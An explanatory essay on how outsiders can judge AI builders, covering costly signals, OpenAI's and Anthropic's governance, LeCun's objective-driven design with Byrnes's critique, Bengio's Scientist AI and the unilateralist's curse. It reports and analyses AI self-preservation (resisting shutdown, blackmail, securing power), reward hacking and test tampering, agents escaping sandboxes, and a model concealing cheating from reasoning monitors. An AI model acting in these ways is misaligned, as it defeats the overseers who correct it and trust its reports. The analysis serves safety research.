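Some critics think the warnings are a sales pitch. Saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and talk of future disasters can distract from faults in the current version. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, accuses Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she complains that since its first safety policy the company has focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as a chatbot's everyday errors. A reputation for concern clearly has commercial value. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also listed Amodei's reputation among the risks for investors.

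The usual reply is that companies are reluctant to admit their products are dangerous, especially to people they are asking for money. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says the risk section takes up nearly a third of the 335-page filing. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the company also warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

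Such admissions could also be expensive in court. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs in such a case could cite a company's own published warnings as evidence that it knew of the danger.

The reply is weaker than it looks because shareholders can also sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its registration statement. A careless company with good lawyers would therefore disclose the risk, just as a careful one would. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

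There is also no visible sign that the warnings put investors off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, and investors had heard Anthropic talk about catastrophe for years.

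A company risks little by warning about AI in general, and the warning may make its product seem more impressive. If it warned that the model it was selling that week deleted customers' files in one task out of a thousand, it would lose sales, and customers could check the figure. The specific warning is much better evidence that the company is willing to lose sales to be honest.

### How an action separates careful from careless builders

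Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic account of how an action can convey what words can't. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see their education. If studying is harder for less productive people, a degree can distinguish more productive applicants from less productive ones, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

The same reasoning applies to builders. An action separates careful builders from careless ones when

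cost to the careful < benefit < cost to the careless.

Suppose a builder gains 10 units of benefit in trust, contracts and recruits by inviting outside inspectors to examine its internal records. A careful builder loses 4 units to the inspection, mostly in staff time, while a careless one loses 15 because the inspectors may also find out what it has neglected.

| Builder | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
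| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Careless | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Careless, once imitation is easier | 10 | 8 | 2 |

At first only careful builders invite inspectors. If 30% of builders are careful, as in the earlier Bayes calculation, an outsider who sees an inspection can raise the estimated probability that the builder is careful from 30% to 100%. Then careless builders learn to choose friendly inspectors and show them only the tidy records, which cuts their cost from 15 units to 8. Every builder now gains by holding an inspection, so seeing one leaves the estimate at 30%. An inspection still costs careful builders 4 units, but it no longer distinguishes them from careless ones.

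That result assumes outsiders keep paying the full reward. Suppose instead that they notice the imitation and make the reward proportional to the chance that an inspected builder is careful. If 300 of 1,000 builders are careful, copying stops being profitable once 75 careless builders do it. At that point, 300 of the 375 inspected builders, or 80%, are careful, and the reward has fallen to 8, the cost of copying. So a signal that some builders fake can still be strong evidence if outsiders adjust for the fakes.

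The action can also be too expensive. If an inspection cost careful builders 12, none of them would hold one, and outsiders would learn nothing from its absence. The difference in cost between builders also has to come from how careful they are. A billion-dollar safety laboratory would ruin a start-up, but a large company could easily afford it, so it mainly shows which company is rich.

### Kinds of costly signal

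The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. CSET distinguishes four kinds of costly signal according to when the sender pays:

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a commitment | Publicly committing to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large facilities for testing AI |
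| Instalment costs | Over the future | Accepting continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

A costly investment can separate careful builders from careless ones if only the careful ones get their money back. For example, a builder that studies how its model works and acts on the findings may save on later repairs, while one that ignores the findings has wasted the investment.

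Anthropic held back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which *Decoding Intentions* counts as an instalment cost. But a delay can have other causes, such as a shortage of chips. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs differently than governments do.

Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers two tests. One is fakeability, or how easily someone can send a signal convincingly without doing what it stands for. A slow gazelle can't fake the high jump that some gazelles make when they see a predator, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A company's ethical principles are closer to the frogs' colours. Rosenstock points out that even if the people who write them are honest about their own intentions, the document may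 be useless for predicting what the company will do.

The other test is context, since the same action can mean different things in different circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's tests, abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided not to release this model to the public because the model was so good at cyberattacks. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Restricting access in this way is hard to fake, because customers would notice if the model went on general sale.

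Withholding a model costs a company a lot if the model is ready to sell, but much less if it is too expensive to run for millions of users or if a few partners will pay well for it. In the announcement, Anthropic also told every potential customer how capable its models had become. Anthropic did withhold the model, but these circumstances make that weaker evidence of its motives.

Signals also become less reliable with use. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the standard example, a colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If outsiders rewarded companies for long system cards, companies would write longer ones, and length would become a less reliable signal.

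A more serious difficulty is that the prize may grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems with costly signals that also apply to companies.

Their "power shift problem" is that a penalty which looks large today may be tiny compared with what a country could gain once it has powerful AI. Suppose the eventual prize for a trusted builder in the example above were worth 1,000 units instead of 10. A careless builder would willingly give up 15 to look careful, then stop pretending once it had the system. To prevent this, the penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed what the builder could gain by breaking it at that point. A company close to AGI might gain more than any fine or loss of reputation could take away.

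The "type shift problem" is that the sender of a signal may change. Governments replace their personnel, and people's aims change as they gain power. A company that is careful when it sends the signal may be careless five years later.

Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make the feared action difficult or impossible, even if the sender later wants to take it. For most companies, the closest equivalent is their legal structure, which can limit what future executives and shareholders can do.

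### What OpenAI's structure bound

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, and capped investors' returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Any returns above an investor's cap were to go to the nonprofit.

The board constrained the managers because it could stop a release or dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. The cap limited investors' returns, which reduced the reward for winning a race. Both looked like costly signals, because founders who cared only about money would have given up more by accepting them than founders who cared about the mission. But a cap of 100 times the investment costs nothing unless the company becomes enormously profitable, so most of the cost lay in the distant future.

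Both also depended on people who could change them. The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. In 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. It also replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, but they let OpenAI remove the cap before it had made the kind of profit the cap was meant to limit.

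Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued in 2024, arguing that the company had betrayed its founding commitment to benefit humanity. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the 2025 restructuring. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict at once and dismissed all his claims.

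The May 2026 outcome left the restructured company in place. It did not settle whether OpenAI had breached its charitable mission, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit, says court never ruled on core allegations*. Musk said he would appeal. He also had his own motives, since he had started a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

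OpenAI's defence is more informative than the verdict. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied it had ever made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and said it had to change because advanced AI needs billions in computing resources. If they were right, the original structure was closer to a non-binding statement than it looked, because OpenAI could abandon it when it became expensive. If they were wrong, there was a binding promise, but the co-founder who sued to enforce it did so too late.

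### What Anthropic's structure binds

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty binds the directors only loosely, because a board acting in good faith could defend most decisions as a balance of the three. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it, so people who would be harmed by an unsafe model can't sue unless they own enough shares.

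The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger constraint. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and can remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. They could in principle install directors who would put safety ahead of profit, and the public shareholders couldn't outvote them.

The seven co-founders also jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the other directors. According to IBTimes Australia, if the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is cancelled without payment.

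The founders' share protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it is weak evidence that they are careful, since technology founders often want to keep control whatever they think about safety. The trust is better evidence because the founders gave up the power to choose most of the board, though how much they gave up is less clear. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

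The trust has not faced a public test in which its trustees wanted to stop a major release and the founders wanted to go ahead. Employees might side with either. Many worry about the danger, but they also own shares that could lose much of their value in a long delay.

Anthropic's contracts, by contrast, give it a reason not to pause for long. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The total is about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.96 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, even before the share sale, and could probably afford a short pause. A pause long enough to stop revenue growing would make the later bills very hard to pay. These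 contracts also constrain Anthropic, and unlike Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary, they set amounts and due dates that creditors can sue to enforce.

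## The case for judging the design of the system

A company can have a sincere founder, an independent board and enough cash for a long pause, and still build a machine that pursues the wrong thing. People who judge the design therefore start by finding out what the builder has trained or programmed the machine to pursue, then ask what it would do if it worked. Similarly, an engineer can check the drawings for a bridge without knowing how much the architect cares about safety.

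Outsiders can judge a system's design only if somebody has published it. Yann LeCun published one in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He is one of the founders of modern AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is a good test case because he would rank near the bottom on stated concern. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He also has a definite plan for keeping a powerful system under control, which outsiders can examine whatever they think of his confidence.

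### How LeCun's system would choose its actions

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine with six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state will change, including the results of actions the machine hasn't taken. The cost module gives any real or predicted state a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. The actor proposes actions, the short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules for the task.

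The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write in advance and the machine can't change. In a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low or a motor overheats, and fall when people nearby are happy. TC is the trainable critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states. It compares its prediction for a state stored in memory with the intrinsic cost the machine recorded later, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference. If a robot's battery has often run flat far from the charger, the critic will learn to assign a high cost to being far away with the battery half empty. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

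To plan, the machine goes through these steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the machine repeats steps 3 to 5 until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or first few actions, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

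Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

Planning is slow, and the machine can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a fast mode, in which a policy module chooses an action directly from a state. The module learns by imitating the results of planning, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking.

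### Is it safe by construction?

Since the machine looks only for actions that lower its cost, LeCun argues that people can control it by writing the right cost function. TIME's *Yann LeCun* quotes him saying that engineers can hard-wire objectives so that the system, "by construction", can't produce an output that breaks its guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists examples he gave in 2025, including subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules. One such rule is not to swing an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

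He contrasts this with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Their developers first train them to predict text, then use further training, called fine-tuning, to improve their behavior. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

Having the goal in a known place is an advantage because engineers could read the intrinsic cost, test it and argue about it. They can't do that with whatever goals a chatbot has picked up from millions of examples. But the 2022 design doesn't guarantee what LeCun promised TIME. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and the configurator can change the weights. A guardrail in such a sum penalizes a forbidden action without ruling it out.

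Suppose a kitchen robot holding a knife has to get past a person. It can squeeze by or wait, and its objective penalizes both delay and danger.

| Plan | Delay | Danger | Total cost | Total if danger has half the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squeeze past | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The robot waits if the weights are equal. If the configurator halves the weight on danger, perhaps because the task is urgent, the robot squeezes past. The code for the danger term is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough for LeCun to make that code unchangeable.

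Engineers could fix this by having the robot discard any plan with a predicted danger above zero, but the rule would only be as reliable as the prediction. If the world model missed a child behind the counter, the robot would predict no danger and go ahead. The rule also wouldn't cover the fast mode, which picks actions without using the world model or the cost. A policy module that has imitated thousands of safe plans will usually act safely, but LeCun criticises this kind of assurance in language models.

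LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people", and easier than others have claimed. But laws mostly govern people who would behave decently anyway, and judges can consider a law's purpose. LeCun's planner would use any loophole that let it better satisfy its objectives.

### What the listed costs would reward

Steven Byrnes, who researches full time how to give brain-like AI good motives, examines the costs that LeCun suggested. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he starts with hunger, pain and curiosity.

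If a machine is penalized for a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it will favor plans that secure its own supply of electricity. It could flatter its owners, or get into a position where it can recharge without asking. The same reasoning applies to penalties for pain and for having nothing new to explore, since people might cause either. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can lead a capable planner to seek control, resources and survival, because these are useful for almost any goal.

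One reply is that the designer could leave those three costs out. Byrnes answers that a machine may need something like curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, raise the same problem. Another reply is that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are good to work with. But most people also have motives such as kindness and friendship. A sociopath lacks those motives and may cooperate only when it serves his own interests.

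LeCun does include costs meant to supply those kinder motives. The machine would feel good when it perceived joy in nearby humans, and bad when it perceived their pain. He gave no code, so Byrnes guessed how it would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each scene from 1 to 10 on five things: interaction with humans, human company, praise for the robot, human joy and human pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and include its score in the intrinsic cost.

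Suppose the score is the sum of the first four ratings minus the fifth. A family lunch might get 8, 7, 8 and 3 on the first four and 1 for pain, for a total of 25. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. That scene could get 10 on each of the first four and 0 for pain, for a total of 40.

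He accepts that such a machine might not do this, because the critic might never learn to associate drugging people with a high score, just as people who have never taken heroin mostly don't crave it. But he argues that nobody has a strong reason to expect the machine to behave well, because two learned predictions have to hold up in situations unlike anything in their training. The frozen network has to score new scenes as people would want, and the critic has to predict those scores correctly for plans nobody has tried.

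Searching for the plan that the critic rates best makes both kinds of error worse. If 1,000 plans are equally bad and the critic makes small random mistakes in rating them, the machine will choose the plan whose badness the critic underestimates most. A machine that could invent new technology would have far stranger plans to choose from, and so larger mistakes to exploit. Byrnes also describes a machine whose score rises when it watches films of happy people. It starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score far more than real happiness does.

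Byrnes is more persuasive about the lack of a solution than about any particular disaster. He thinks a safe intrinsic cost probably exists, since human brains have some mechanism that makes most people care about others. But he allows that this mechanism might work only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

### Attempts to repair the design

Several readers defended the proposal. One pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably take the machine's internal description of the world as its input, rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the score generalise, but would make the examples harder for people to label. He also asked how a frozen cost could work if the machine kept learning and its internal descriptions kept changing. A number that meant "someone is smiling" in January might mean something else by June, but the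 cost would still score it as a smile.

Another reader suggested slowing the machine's learning, perhaps so much that its high-level picture of the world hardly changed in five years. People and monitoring tools could then keep up. This would address the problem of shifting descriptions, but the builder would have to sell a machine that learned about the world more slowly than its competitors' did.

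The same reader proposed an "altruism controller", which would record how much of each plan's appeal came from kind motives and how much from self-interested ones such as power or resources. If the appeal of a plan for the whole day suddenly came mostly from gaining resources, the controller would make the robot reconsider. He accepted that the controller might fail, or that the robot might tamper with it. It would also have the same faults as the happiness score, since it would count the heroin plan as overwhelmingly kind.

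Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but the obvious versions of this penalty would also stop the machine from learning new things or doing research. He thinks tools for reading what the critic has learned could also help, because engineers could then check directly whether the machine's preferences match their intentions.

LeCun later responded by naming subservience as a guardrail. This is a sensible addition, because people could still correct the machine if another part of its cost function were wrong. But someone still has to write a program that measures subservience, and a score based on signs of human approval would have the same weakness as one based on signs of human happiness.

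LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. AMI Labs says its systems will be "controllable and safe" and plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* quotes LeCun calling them "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models.

This is easy to believe of the company's first products, which are aimed at industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. The engineers of a chemical plant can list the temperatures and pressures that it must never reach, and a planner that respects those limits could well be safer than a chatbot with access to the valves. Such a list is much harder to write for a machine that can do anything a person can. LeCun hopes to build one eventually, but doesn't expect to soon. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup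 Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports him saying that there won't be "a country of geniuses in a data center next year".

LeCun is still confident when he discusses those later machines. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he says that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". His reason is that people use these tools to help themselves. That explains why people would want to stay in charge, but Byrnes asked whether the machine, given its costs, would let them.

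### Rewards that change with experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed another design in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and adjusts itself to get more reward. Silver and Sutton argue that AI can't go much further by imitating human text, and that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods.

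The reward would come from measurements of the world. For a user who wanted to get fitter, for example, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a single reward. The user's feedback would adjust the network whenever it rewarded the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton present this as a safety benefit, because if people became concerned about a system set to make paperclips, its reward could be changed long before it used up the planet's resources. They also acknowledge that systems which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

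Byrnes published a reply in April 2025 with almost the same title as his critique of LeCun. Measurements used as rewards are easy to cheat. For example, a fitness system could raise the step count by strapping the counter to a dog. User feedback is supposed to catch this, but a system rewarded for user satisfaction can also earn that reward through flattery, deception or pressure. And if people change the reward when they see worrying signs, a system that can foresee this will do better on its current reward by hiding those signs.

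Silver and Sutton's answer works as long as people can see the system's mistakes and the system is still too weak to prevent a correction. Goertzel assumed the same of his artificial toddlers. That assumption is reasonable for a fitness app. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build far more powerful systems that learn from experience, and the assumption is much riskier for those systems.

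### A system with no goals of its own

Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, draws the opposite lesson about design. If almost any goal can lead a capable planner to seek control, one solution is to build a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions. The system would give probabilities for its answers and be rewarded in training only for accuracy. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

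Such a system could also guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent would have to stop if the chance was too high. If ten theories fit the evidence equally well, and nine predict that an action is harmless while the tenth predicts a disaster, Scientist AI would report a 10% chance of disaster, which is far too high to go ahead. If the world model in LeCun's planner had settled on one of the nine, the planner would predict no harm.

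LeCun rejects the whole premise in a post quoted by the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), saying that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but attributes this to their lack of objectives, because they merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants machines that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

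His first point depends partly on wording, since accuracy is an objective too. The important difference is that an accurate answer doesn't require the system to change anything in the world. Bengio's design does better than LeCun's on Byrnes's test, because a system that only predicts gains nothing from securing its own electricity. But people could easily turn it into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most probably make a company rich, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The person and the predictor together would then pursue a goal very effectively, even though the predictor still had no goals.

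The safety claim also depends on whether training produces the system the plan describes. A network Bengio's team rewarded only for accuracy might still learn something else, and nobody could find that out by reading the proposal.

### What a design can tell an outsider today

All three proposals are easier to criticise than a finished product because they leave much undecided. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) said that researchers had yet to work out exactly how to train the critic and how to build the configurator. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) still calls the configurator underspecified. The configurator sets the weights on the guardrails, so any judgement about the safety of LeCun's system is partly a guess about a component that nobody has designed.

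Byrnes objected to treating human welfare as one more detail to fill in later, though he knew that LeCun had written the paper to invite comments, and it's normal for an early paper to be vague. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and gave a few sentences to whether it would care about people, Byrnes wrote, the sensible response would be to stop everything else until they had worked that out. An outsider who wouldn't go that far can still see how much work LeCun thought each part needed, because he spends pages on how the world model should learn and a few sentences on empathy.

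Critics can also be wrong about what a builder will make, and the more details they have to fill in, the less their criticism applies to the builder. Byrnes's heroin example is about a scoring system that he invented, and he offered to revise his criticism if LeCun had something else in mind. Byrnes's argument about hunger and curiosity is better supported, because LeCun listed both.

The companies most likely to build powerful AI soon all train large language models in broadly similar ways. LeCun himself calls the result a "monoculture", according to Observer. Judging the design might therefore lead a critic to conclude that all these companies are dangerous, or that none of them is, but it gives an outsider hardly any reason to trust one more than another.

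AI companies also train their products to do more than imitate text, contrary to LeCun's description of them as aimless imitators. LeCun and Manyika discuss how developers have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to score higher. A computer can do the checking for programs and mathematical proofs. Companies now use a great deal of this training to produce agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that when such agents went rogue in 2026, LeCun blamed leaks in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A leak explains how an agent got out, but explaining why it tried requires looking at what its training rewarded.

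That makes the rewards the most useful thing to know about a language model's design. A company that rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests will also reward it for tampering with the tests, unless something catches the cheating. Two companies with identical networks could differ greatly in what they reward. But companies publish very little about this, so outsiders seldom learn which tasks a model trained on, how the graders scored it, or how often it got away with cheating.

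Companies are more open about the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions, so that the company's rules override those of a business using the model, which override a user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement and explains the reasons behind its principles, but gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Anyone with an account can test a model on a case where the rules give a clear answer. But these documents only describe the behaviour a company wants, and training may have rewarded something else.

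It also matters whether the graders see the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that one of their models wrote openly about how it would cheat on coding tasks. After training penalised it for writing such thoughts, it often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. A company therefore has a better chance of noticing a problem if its graders don't see the reasoning. An outsider can ask every company about this and compare the answers, but usually can't check them.

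## The case that no single builder is the right thing to judge

The leading companies train similar systems, hire people from one another and read one another's papers. Some writers therefore doubt that an outsider can learn much about the danger by judging builders one at a time, whether by their words, their incentives or their designs. A builder that would never release a harmful system can still publish an idea that someone else uses in one. If it holds back a system, a rival may still release a similar one.

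### Who starts an AGI project

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. At an AGI conference, he met the head of a corporate project who rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible. Yudkowsky thought nobody could know enough about minds to build one and still be a creationist, but the man had started anyway. One reader didn't care what the man believed in his spare time.

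Yudkowsky blamed a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people observed aren't typical. In the early days of AI, gifted researchers such as John McCarthy tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, people of that ability knew it was beyond them and worked on narrower problems. That left AGI mostly to people who underrated the difficulty, so their confidence was poor evidence that they could build it.

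Yudkowsky worried less about any one builder than about "the mob of them", who could learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks that worked. Natural selection produced human intelligence in a similar way, through lucky successes that built on one another without any understanding behind them. He thought a community of researchers might produce an AI with about as little control over the result. Another reader thought an invention was safer for society if more people took part in it. More people can find more faults, but that only helps if they find them before somebody runs the system.

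The part about ability is out of date, since large companies now compete for the best-known AI researchers. The part about sharing holds up better. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and that same year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way of training a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety work. OpenAI later used both to make ChatGPT. An outsider could have assessed each of those teams correctly in 2017 without foreseeing what their work would lead to.

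In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) counts himself among the people who had underrated the problem. In late 2002 he realized that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, to the extent they were coherent, would have led to disaster. He had meant well, and had made careful arguments for going ahead at full speed despite the risk of a fundamental mistake. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of making an AI friendly, but he carried on, partly because researchers who admitted they weren't ready to write code lost standing in the field.

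He never had a program ready to run, so nobody knows what he would have done at the last moment. But an outsider who interviewed him in 2001 would have met a sincere man who knew there was a safety problem and was pressing on anyway.

He also realized that he was "not being graded on a curve". The best project can still kill everyone if the problem is harder than its builders think. An outsider can therefore rank builders correctly by how careful they are and still not know whether the most careful one is careful enough.

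### How well-meaning builders go wrong as a group

Yudkowsky's selection effect arises because some researchers understand less than others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a selection effect that would arise even if all builders were equally able and wanted only the common good. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, and that action is harmful, the person most likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its value.

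One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one person for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland.

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

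The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of building some system, negative if it would do more harm than good. Each builder estimates V with a random error and builds if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then the probability that a given builder wrongly goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the probability that at least one of N builders does is

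P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A builder then goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time.

| Number of builders | Chance that at least one builds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The builders that go ahead put the value at about +0.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high. They are sincere, so an interviewer would find no bad motive. They may also have reasoned well and been misled by an experiment. Those that decline put the value at about −1.3. An outsider who listens only to active builders therefore hears from an unrepresentative group, and should also ask people who could have built the system but chose not to.

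The number of builders that matters in AI may be small. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other builders will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. With two builders, the chance that at least one errs is only 29%. But builders face a new decision with every model, and if two builders each make five such decisions, the chance is back to 82%, provided their errors are independent from one decision to the next as well as between builders.

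### What consultation changes

Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to lift the curse. With the ten builders above, they would have these effects:

| Rule | Chance that someone builds |
| --- | --- |
| Each builder acts on its own estimate | 82% |
| Each builder goes ahead only if its estimate is above +1 | 21% |
| One builder, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% |
| At least six of the ten must be in favour | 0.2% |
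| The builders average their estimates and act on the result | 0.08% |

Builders can adopt the stricter threshold of +1 without communicating. Each can reason that if it alone wants to go ahead, it has probably made a mistake. It also needs to know roughly how many others there are, because the threshold should rise with their number. In a version of the model where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, the best threshold is 0.54 for two builders and 1 for four.

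Sharing evidence works so well here because the builders' errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Real builders use similar methods and read the same research, so they probably share some mistakes. If half the variance of each builder's error is common to all ten, acting on the average goes wrong about 9% of the time. This is still far better than each builder acting alone, but they can't correct a mistake they all share by consulting one another.

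The outcome of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who stayed away from the field because it seemed too dangerous, as well as the billions who would have to live with the result.

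Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their advice would have done good in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the historical objection that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who did damage, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some extra defiance helped.

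The historical record is weaker evidence about powerful AI than about leaks and unpopular theories. A society can recover from many bad ideas and keep the few good ones only if none of the bad ones destroys it.

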